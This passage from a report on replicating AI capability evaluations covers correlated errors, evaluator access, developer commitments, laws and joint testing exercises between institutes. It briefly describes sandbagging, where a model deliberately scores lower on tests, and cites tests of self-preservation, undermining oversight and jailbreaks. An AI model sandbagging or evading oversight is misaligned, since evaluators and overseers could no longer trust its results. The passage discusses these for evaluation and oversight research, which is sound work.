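| 1 | 0.01 | none |

A modest correlation therefore removes most of the benefit, and making both teams more careful doesn't restore it. If each team cut its chance of a flaw to 0.1%, a double flaw would be 1,000 times rarer than a single one if the teams were independent. With r = 0.3, it would be only 3.3 times rarer, because the reduction can't exceed 1/r.

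We can put this result back into the formula for the chance of catastrophe. Suppose that chance is one in a billion if at least one of the two arguments is sound, and one in a thousand if both are flawed. With one team, the total chance was about one in a million. A fully independent second team lowers it to about two in a billion, but a second team with r = 0.3 lowers it only to about three in ten million.

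The formula gives the chance that both teams' work is flawed, which is higher than the chance that both report the same wrong answer. Suppose one team analysing the sulfur dioxide tank misreads 20,000 pounds as 2,000 and calculates 3.1 miles, while the other uses the constants for towns and calculates 4.5 miles. Both are wrong, but because their answers differ, they know to look for an error. Two wrong answers are most likely to match when they come from a shared error, so a replicator should be more concerned about what the second team has in common with the first than about how careful it is.

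Nobody can measure r for two particular teams, because that would take a long record of whether each team was right or wrong on the same cases. The closest thing to a measurement comes from software.

### Separately written programs that fail together

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers proposed making critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and choosing the output by a vote among the versions. The proposal depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

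Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests, different for every student, before entering the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a separate program that others had already tested heavily. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

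Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the shared faults occurred in programs by students from both universities.

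These results also give a rough value for r. The counts of joint failures imply that an average pair of programs both failed about 13 of the million tests, compared with about 0.4 if they had failed independently. If q in the formula is now the chance that a program fails a given test, a correlation of only about 0.02 is enough to produce this difference. The second program was still well worth having, because joint failures were about 54 times rarer than failures of a single program, though independence would have made them nearly 2,000 times rarer.

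The shared mistakes were the kind people make when they overlook the same thing. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered the case where the angle between them is zero but forgot the one where it is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused either mistake.

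A bitter dispute followed. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and three of his former students objected that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise with too little testing, and that their own experiment had found very few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA researchers had counted faults but never tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. The shared cosine mistake made programs fail together on only eight tests, while some faults that looked unrelated repeatedly caused failures on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which one of the critics had worked on and whose results also rejected independence.

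Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on independence itself, because their critics had no competing test of it. One critic argued that a vote goes wrong only when programs give similar wrong answers. In an aircraft, a computer with no majority answer has also failed, but the point is fair for two teams checking an estimate, since they can look again if they disagree. Knight and Leveson noted that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. In a replication, a detailed specification makes the two results comparable, but any mistake in it goes into both, so it should define the question exactly and leave the method open.

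AI has made the experiment easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was again geometric, with the agents drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference, and many pairs of programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

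Voting still helped because it removed mistakes that only one program made, though it left the shared ones. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, while no voting group of three failed more than 419.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found something similar across 224 smaller problems and twelve models. Groups of three or five programs achieved less than half of the improvement they would have if their failures had been independent, and less than 30% when one model had written them all. Using different models therefore helps only somewhat, and two teams whose code comes from the same AI model should count that code as partly shared, even if neither has seen the other's.

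### Three centres and one asteroid

Recalculation works well when the question is exact, the theory is sound and new data arrive quickly. All three conditions held for asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile discovered on December 27, 2024. It was about 60 metres across, and for a few weeks it seemed to have a small chance of hitting Earth on December 22, 2032.

NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies, the European Space Agency's (ESA's) Near-Earth Object Coordination Centre, and NEODyS in Italy each use their own system to calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth. Each fits an orbit to the asteroid's measured positions, works out how uncertain that orbit is, and calculates what share of the possible orbits hit the Earth. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a NASA review, gives most of their figures, and the International Asteroid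 Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) gives the last ones.

| Date in 2025 | NASA | ESA | NEODyS |
|---|---|---|---|
| About January 21 | 0.5% | 0.99% | 0.89% |
| January 27 | over 1% | over 1% | over 1% |
| February 18 | 3.1% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| February 24 | 0.004% | 0.004% | 0.004% |

Japan's space agency, using its own software, consistently got similar but slightly lower results. Having several centres also protected against outages. When wildfires forced NASA's laboratory in California to shut down its servers in January, the European centres kept working.

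The twofold gap around January 21 came mainly from judgements about the data. Telescopes differ in accuracy, so each centre decides how much weight to give each measurement and which ones to discard. On January 22 and 23 the three centres met to trace the differences. According to *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), a set of slides by a NASA analyst, they agreed that small differences were acceptable but that "1% should be crossed at the same time". The network warns the United Nations at 1%, and all three centres' estimates crossed that level four days later.

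Borzych writes that the centres checked one another's data and kept their own methods. *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025), the centres' joint account, also describes regular exchanges of orbits and long discussions about how to weight the measurements. This coordination was sensible, since three conflicting warnings would have confused people. But it partly produced the close agreement after January 23, so the figures from before the meetings better show how far apart the centres were when working alone.

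The agreement confirmed the orbit calculation, because a serious bug in one centre's software would almost certainly have made its result differ by more than the choice of data could explain. It could not confirm the observations, because all three centres took them from the same clearing house, the Minor Planet Center. Somebody suggested that a telescope had caught the asteroid in 2018, although it would have been far too faint for that telescope to see. The centres didn't use the sighting, but if they had, all three could have agreed on the same wrong orbit.

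The protection against bad data came from the telescopes rather than the centres. At least 63 observatories and other instruments published observations, and Farnocchia lists as one lesson that using several observers kept the centres from chasing one station's errors. New observations also settled the question, which recalculation could not have done. The probability fell below 1% within two days of its peak, and on March 8 the centres ruled out an impact. The 3.1% was still a fair summary of what the earlier measurements allowed. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4 during a Torino scale* (2026) recounts that the 2004 alert over the asteroid Apophis ended in the same way, when astronomers found older images of it in an archive.

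### What AI evaluators share

Evaluators of AI models have few of these advantages. They have no settled theory of what a model can do and no observation a month later to show who was right. They also depend much more on the organisation whose work they are checking. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

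A veto over publication is especially harmful for capability tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four evaluators run the radio test on one model and get 21, 24, 27 and 33 repairs, and the developer blocks the last report. Readers see only three independent results, all below the threshold of 30. But a capability score shows the minimum a model can do, so if the 33 repairs were genuine, that result outweighs the other three together. The developer also has the most reason to block that result. The second team should therefore settle its right to publish before it starts, including what it may say if the developer objects.

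Financial dependence on the developer is harder to fix. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to stop testing once it gets a reassuring result, and outsiders couldn't tell, because elicitation has no natural stopping point. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and use standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient one, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Public funding removes the fee, but even a government body like CAISI needs the developer's goodwill, whatever level of model access it negotiates, because its agreements are voluntary.

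Staff move between developers and evaluators, and Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods in both directions. These would reduce the temptation to please a future employer but wouldn't address shared training, since someone who learned elicitation at a developer still knows the same techniques a year later. Banning such people would be a mistake, because few others know how to elicit a model's best performance. A better team would mix them with people who trained elsewhere, such as professional hackers for a hacking test, although Knight and Leveson's results are a reason not to expect too much from varied backgrounds.

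If two teams use the same benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, leaked answers can inflate both scores and badly made tasks can lower both. The agreement between AISI and Irregular about token budgets is more convincing because they used different exercises. But when two evaluators use different tasks, they can't easily tell whether a gap between their scores comes from the tasks or from the testing. If the budget allows, the second team should run part of the first team's set, to check the software and scoring, and then a set of its own.

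Matching scores are most suspect when they are low. If two teams both get 21 repairs, they may have found the model's limit, or they may both have ended their runs at a million tokens, before the model reached it.

### Purposes and levels of outside assessment

Two documents describe what an outside assessor of AI models might do, and they start from different concerns. One is a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, which distinguishes three purposes for third-party assessments.

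In *confirmation*, the assessor examines the developer's own assessment, either by repeating the developer's tests (a re-run) or by reviewing the methods and the reasoning from results to conclusions. In *robustness*, the assessor uses its own methods or tries to break the model's safeguards, which is the closest of the three to an independent derivation. In *supplementation*, outsiders provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks, such as biologists who help design a test. This can greatly improve the developer's assessment, but it doesn't check it, because the outsiders' work becomes part of what someone else would have to check.

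The case for sorting assessments by purpose is that good assessors are scarce and full repetition is expensive. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from any capability threshold, while a model near one might also need robustness testing. It also recommends repeating results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. It reports that re-runs have often revealed errors in the original testing, or scores that shift with small changes in a prompt's wording. The weakness of this approach is that the developer decides which purpose to pursue, when and how deeply, so a company could commission mostly supplementation and still truthfully say that outside experts took part.

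Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much a reader can rely on an audit's result. The levels rise as the auditor takes less on the company's word. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models. Level 2 requires more non-public information and covers risks across the whole company, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

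The case for levels is that "independently assessed" can now describe anything from a week with the public version of a model to a long investigation inside the company, and most readers can't tell which. With a level on the report, they could tell, and insurers and governments could ask for a specific level. But companies and auditors may treat a level as a formality, a risk that Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. The levels also measure trust in the company more than trust in the test. Even if an auditor confirmed at a high level that a company ran exactly the tests it described, those tests could still be poor at finding the danger. Brundage and colleagues try to prevent this by asking that auditors set their own measures and criteria. Neither document comes from a disinterested party, since several of the proposal's authors work at organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and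 Apollo Research.

The two schemes cover different things, so a replication plan can use both. Suppose a developer reports that its model repaired 29 radios, one below the threshold. A re-run would show whether 29 is accurate, while a robustness test might show that better elicitation gets 33. If there is money for only one, the robustness test is usually the better choice, because confirming the 29 would not show what a determined user could achieve. Neither test can show whether the evaluator received the same model that the developer will release. The assurance level addresses that question, and at a low level the evaluator has to rely on the developer's word.

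## Getting access to the model: agreements, laws and government limits

A second team can recalculate the danger from a tank of sulfur dioxide using a few published numbers, but to repeat the radio test it needs the model, which usually only the developer can supply. The developer therefore has a lot of influence over whether anyone checks its results and how thoroughly. In 2026 the US government also intervened, asking two developers to withhold new models from British testers until American testers had finished with them.

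### What a second evaluator needs

Most basically, a replicator needs the same version of the model that the first team tested. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change significantly in the 20 working days before its release. If one team tests a version from the start of that period and another tests one from the end, their scores may differ only because of the extra training. Developers also retire old models, so the model may no longer be available to a replicator a year later. Charnock and colleagues therefore think it important for replication that evaluators keep access to a model after newer ones have replaced it.

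If the first team tested a version without safeguards, the second team needs that version too, or it may count refusals as failed repairs. Developers can supply a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. They can also switch off their classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. If a developer does neither, access to the model's written reasoning, which developers often hide from the public, would help the second team tell which failures were refusals.

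A full test can also take a lot of time and computing. Suppose the second team gives the model ten attempts at each of the 50 radios, with ten million tokens per attempt, for a total of 5 billion tokens. If the developer limits the team to 200,000 tokens a minute, the test will take more than 17 days of continuous running. A team with one week of access would have to cut either the tokens per attempt, which may lower the score, or the number of attempts, which makes the score less precise.

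The second team also needs the developer's settings and its results for each radio, so that the two teams can trace any difference between their totals.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort the access a developer can give evaluators into three levels. At level 1, or "black-box" access, evaluators can give the model tasks and read its output. At level 2, or "grey-box" access, they can retrain the model and see some of its inner workings. At level 3, or "white-box" access, they can see and change all of its inner workings. At each level, the developer also gives evaluators information and time.

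| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Helpful-only version, visible reasoning, versions from earlier in training, classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over randomness, the probabilities behind each word | All internal activity, fine-tuning towards any objective, direct access to the classifiers |
| Information | Instructions and tools the developer gives the model, topics in its training data, statements about the developer's own tests | Detailed description of the developer's test methods, settings used when the model runs | Full test reports and transcripts, design of the software around the model |
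| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

Level 1 is enough to re-implement a test that has been fully described, or for an independent derivation that relies on prompts and tools, because the evaluators bring their own tasks. It is much less useful for checking the developer's own test, because the developer only has to make statements about that test. For example, OpenAI once assured the evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance has some value, but it includes no numbers that an evaluator could compare with its own.

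Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators at level 1, the lowest level, have too little time to design tests or repeat them. This is odd, since they also give level 1 at least 20 working days, far more than some evaluators have had in practice. AISI and Apollo Research, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

Level 2 lets evaluators re-implement the developer's test, because they learn its methods and settings. They can also fine-tune the model, which often brings out abilities that prompting misses. Access to probabilities makes some tests more precise. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first and picks the right answer 60% of the time. Asking it ten times gives an estimate with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 15 percentage points, while reading the model's probabilities gives the 60% directly. Probabilities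 would help much less with the radio test, where a repair depends on thousands of words and many measurements.

Level 3 helps evaluators detect "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it can. Two teams that only prompt such a model could get the same low score and take the agreement as confirmation, and more prompting might never reveal the problem. Evaluators who can examine or alter the model's internal activity have a better chance of noticing it. The transcripts also let them compare results task by task, as the ASSURANCE organisers compared release rates and distances, and reviewers can read the transcripts too.

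None of the levels explicitly includes the developer's test tasks and code, so even level 3 does not guarantee that an outside evaluator can re-run the developer's tests. According to public information, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model when Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026. The evidence that these methods work comes from models that anyone can download.

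Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its design, a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Developers also need staff to set up and supervise the access. Charnock and colleagues answer that evaluators can work remotely through temporary accounts that record what they do, while the model stays on the developer's servers. They conclude that level 2 access is clearly feasible. Companies have already granted many of its parts on separate occasions, including fine-tuning and word probabilities. This is good evidence that each part is feasible, but weaker evidence that a company could provide them all at once in the weeks before a launch.

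A developer can also mix the levels. For example, giving testers precise probabilities can partly make up for a short test, but giving them many internal documents can't, because they won't have time to read them.

### What developers have promised

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they would handle catastrophic risks. The research group SaferAI scored these frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and one of the criteria is third-party replication of capability tests.

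| Score for third-party replication | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic |
| 25% | OpenAI, Amazon |
| 10% | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI |
| 0% | Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA |

The criterion is easier to meet than its name suggests. A company meets it if outsiders repeat its tests, but also if outsiders run the tests instead of the company, which leaves only one result and nothing to compare it with.

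Even so, the best score was 50%. Anthropic had promised to publish key evaluation materials and ask outside experts for input, but not to have anyone reproduce or audit its results. OpenAI had promised to work with third parties on independent evaluations only if it decided a model warranted deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Amazon had committed to having outside specialists attack its models to find weaknesses, but not to having them repeat its benchmarks or uplift trials.

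The order of the top two is debatable. Published materials help replicators, but OpenAI's conditional promise seems closer to the criterion. Both companies kept the choice for themselves. All twelve companies scored zero on a separate criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. A developer could therefore give evaluators excellent access and still object to their reports.

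SaferAI acknowledges the limits of these scores. It judged only what the frameworks promise, so a company can score badly despite allowing thorough outside testing, or score well while breaking its promises. It did not assess the quality of the commitments, so a company could meet the criterion with a weak evaluator. The line between 25% and 50% is a matter of judgement, although two further researchers reviewed every score. The study also used Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, but it doesn't seem to have scored G42 more favourably as a result.

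Developers' practice can differ from their frameworks. Google DeepMind scored only 10%, but by October 2026 AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The scores are a better guide to a developer's commitments than to its future behavior, and a replicator planning a test for next year needs to know both.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, and a company can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice. The Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to their own testing. It waives this requirement if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any.

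The Code says that evaluators must have "appropriate" access, but is vague about what that means. Appropriate access may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", and Charnock and colleagues designed their three levels to match these terms. The matching is their own interpretation, and they accept that others may disagree. For example, the Code says that evaluators who monitor a model after its release should get the version with the fewest safeguards and see its reasoning. Charnock and colleagues sensibly infer that evaluators need the same access before release, but a company's lawyers could argue otherwise.

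The Code is more exact about time, treating at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. On other points, "best practice" means the techniques that model providers generally accept as best, so the standard depends partly on the companies it is supposed to bind. The Code also doesn't settle whether outside evaluators should repeat the company's tests or run different ones, so a company could comply fully without having its most important result independently checked.

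California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. They must publish a framework that describes their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators took part. SaferAI notes that a company can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as one. A promise to arrange outside tests when the company thinks a model warrants them is hard to violate, because the company can decide that no model does.

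Britain has no such law. According to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, technology secretary Peter Kyle said in February 2025 that the government would make developers' voluntary testing agreements with AISI mandatory. In October 2026 the agreements were still voluntary.

### The dispute over who tests first

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary scheme that would give the government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also restricted the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October, argues that the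 result works like a licensing system despite the order's statement.

Business Standard, apparently describing the same episode, reports that the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A ban worded that way would affect American evaluators as well as foreign institutes, because American evaluators also employ foreign nationals.

On September 1 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, which AISI had not tested, a first for an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI had not tested the model. He added that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models and had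 tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*).

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also said that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra fits this policy only if American testers had already tested the model.

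The British government argued that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could handle them alone. It also had a more practical interest, because Britain has no major AI developer of its own and uses advanced models to find weaknesses in government computers before attackers do. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that two British pilot projects had helped identify and deal with more than a thousand vulnerabilities. Both governments therefore wanted early access mainly to protect their own systems.

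On October 12 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a US reversal that followed lobbying by Narayan. The public evidence for a full reversal is limited. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that Narayan did not list all the models and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan said that a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

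Two agreements from autumn 2026 promise more outside scrutiny but don't settle who gets access. On November 9, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and set no deadlines, The Next Web reported that month. That wording gives companies at least as much discretion as the EU Code does.

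The other agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed under the accord to hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against. An audit of internal controls is also closer to a review than to a second test.

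### Testing in sequence or in parallel

A rule that one government tests first makes replication harder even if the second government later gets the model. Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 30 working days and each government needs 20 days to test it. If they test in parallel, both finish on day 20 and have ten days to compare results and investigate differences. If they test in sequence, the second government has only ten days to test before the release, which leaves no time to compare results. Delaying the release to day 50 would allow both full tests and the ten-day comparison, but a developer with competitors has a strong reason not to delay.

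Testing in sequence also makes a disagreement harder to explain. The developer may keep training the model while the first government tests it, or change it in response to what that government finds. The second government would then be testing a different model, which may show whether a fix worked but doesn't replicate the first result. The second team may also hear the first result before it starts. If that result is reassuring, the team has less reason to push hard on elicitation, which might have shown that the first score was too low.

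The American argument still has some force. A model that is very good at hacking could help anyone who uses it to find holes in US government systems, and it makes sense to fix those before others get access. Remote access doesn't remove this concern, because a tester can use the model without having a copy. But the argument applies mainly to hacking, and gives little reason to delay a British test of whether the model can help a novice with chemistry.

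Giving the first government a short head start would also take much less time than running the two evaluations one after the other. In the example above, the second government could begin five days after the first and still finish on day 25. Even a brief delay could spoil the comparison unless the developer kept an unchanged copy of the model for both teams and the first team kept its results to itself until the second had finished.

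### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, which solves most of the problems above for a replicator. Two teams can confirm that they have identical files, and nobody can update or withdraw their saved copies. The teams can also remove the safeguards, examine the model's internal activity and take as long as they like, without asking anyone's permission.

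This freedom starts only when the developer publishes the weights. Before that, an outside evaluator depends on the developer for access, as with a closed model. The stakes are higher, though, because a developer can't recall files that thousands of people have downloaded. A replication after release can correct the record but can't change the decision to publish.

Elicitation is still as hard with an open-weight model, and in one respect harder, because attackers can fine-tune the model on whatever they like and a realistic test has to include that. OpenAI's framework gives fine-tuning as an example of what its tests should include if it plans to release a model's weights. But fine-tuning has no natural stopping point either. Suppose two teams download the same radio model. One uses it as it is and gets 21 repairs, while the other first trains it on 500 repair manuals and gets 33. Both teams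 have full access to the model, but they still disagree about whether it crosses the threshold of 30.

Scores can also differ because each team may remove the model's safeguards in its own way, and a clumsy method of training out refusals can damage other abilities. The developer of a closed model can avoid this by giving both teams the same helpful-only version. Teams testing an open-weight model should exchange their modified weights as well as their scores, so that each can run the other's version on its own set-up. If the first team also gets 33 with the second team's version, the difference came from the training on repair manuals rather than from how the teams ran the test.

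## Running the same capability test in two laboratories

Two laboratories testing the same model can get different scores, even on school arithmetic. The Network learned this in the first of three joint exercises its members ran between November 2024 and July 2025. The exercises were meant to study testing methods, and none fully replicated a test of a high-risk capability. They are still the best public evidence of why two laboratories' results differ, and most of the procedure later in this section draws on them.

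### Three joint exercises

For the first exercise, in autumn 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), all three ran GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, which asks questions about short texts, including some the texts don't answer. The Network knew both tests were probably too easy for current models, but it wanted to learn about the process. The US institute also ran a test in 14 languages, which nobody repeated.

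For the maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples. Singapore's model run scored 89.9%, the UK's 94.8% and the US's 96.4%. The teams then shared their code and logs, read transcripts together and traced the differences to the limit on how many tokens the model could use for reasoning and the way each team's program extracted the final answer from the model's text. A program that checks for "18", for example, might mark "$18.00" as wrong. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

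On SQuAD2.0, the differences came from deliberate choices. The scores are F1 scores, which measure how closely the words of an answer match the words of the correct answer.

| Team | Worked examples | Reasoning before answering | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The US team had spent extra time improving its prompts for this test, and its score was more than 9 points above the UK's. That gap is bigger than the one Singapore's faulty settings caused on the maths problems. But the US set-up differed from the UK's in both the reasoning and the instructions, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference helped more.

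Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris in February 2025. Singapore asked two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, questions in ten languages about subjects such as privacy and crime. Members who spoke each language then checked the answers and the automatic grading. Only Australia and Japan repeated any tests, in Mandarin and Japanese respectively, to see whether the computers and software that ran the models affected the results. The Network's summary gives no figures for that comparison.

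It does report that human reviewers disagreed with the automatic graders in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Even within one language, and with detailed guides, reviewers could judge the same answer differently.

The second exercise also included hacking tests. The UK ran Mistral Large ten times on each of the 40 tasks in Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, in English and again in translation. It also ran the model ten times on each of 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark. The members had agreed on the prompts and software beforehand, which avoided much of the debugging that the first exercise had needed. Only the UK ran the tests, and other members analysed the transcripts, so there was no second laboratory's score to compare.

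*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise in full. It tested agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. The nine members that took part did not include the US, although the hacking tests used an American version of Cybench.

In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. A model could pass by, for example, refusing a harmful request or ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a file. Depending on the language, the larger model passed 33–57% of the tasks and the smaller one 14–35%. Two AI judges disagreed with the human markers on 15–36% and 23–41% of tasks respectively, and both were usually more lenient. The humans also disagreed with one another, for example about whether it was safe to send a patient's data to a doctor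 without removing the name. Two laboratories marking the same transcripts could therefore report different pass rates.

The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking part on two models, called E and F in the published results. The tasks came from Cybench and Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. All three laboratories started from the same baseline settings, and each then changed different ones.

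| Setting | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (how random the model's choice of words is) | From 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's score on Intercode fell by 39%. Model F's scores changed little. |
| Token limit | From 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost none |
| Number of attempts | Up to 10 per task | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off. |
| Tools | One of two main tools removed | No significant effect on scores overall, but much higher token use |
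| Prompt | Extra instructions about reasoning | No significant effect overall |

The choice of benchmark affected the score far more than any of these settings. Model E solved about two-thirds of the Intercode tasks but only about a tenth of the Cybench tasks.

These results do not show that the settings are generally unimportant. AISI later found that stronger models gain a lot from larger token budgets, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* warns that a low limit could hide the abilities of more capable models. The results also do not show how closely the three laboratories agree. The shared baseline came closest to a replication, but the main statistical analysis did not account for which laboratory did each run, so it can't separate differences between laboratories from chance.

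### Joint tests with only one set of results

In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test advanced models together. Later that year they published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. The institutes described their tests as "separate but complementary", meaning they mostly ran different tests on the same model. Raconteur reports that the two models posed similar cybersecurity risks, that o1 had trouble using tools, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far better than other models at biological research but had weaker safeguards. Dividing the work let the institutes run a wider range of tests, but it couldn't show whether one institute would have reproduced the other's scores.

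In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 got through an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Here too, the institutes published one set of results rather than separate British and American scores.

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's tests in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. The tests covered flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, willingness to help people do harm, and the ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight. They ran in simulated settings with some of the safeguards around the models switched off. The researchers found OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and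 o4-mini, at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 caused more concern, especially because they were more willing to help with misuse.

OpenAI (2025) ran its own safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models were good at putting their built-in rules ahead of users' conflicting instructions. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's rules. In a test of whether models make up facts, they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions.

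Both companies called this an alignment exercise, so they focused on how models tend to behave. Behaviour is also easier for rivals to test than dangerous capability, because a public model's refusal of a harmful request is useful in a test of behaviour but spoils a test of capability. For a full capability test, each company would have had to give its competitor a helpful-only model and its best advice on elicitation. Each company got an outside view of its models, but each ran its own tests on the other's models. A replication would have required both to run the same test on the same model.

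### Before the real test

To replicate a capability test, two laboratories agree on a specification, freeze the model and the tasks, record every setting, and try out their set-ups on a shared calibration task. They then run the test separately, read the transcripts and compare results.

The specification should cover everything in the earlier table for the radio test, and also what the score is supposed to show. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim and recommends a different set-up for each:

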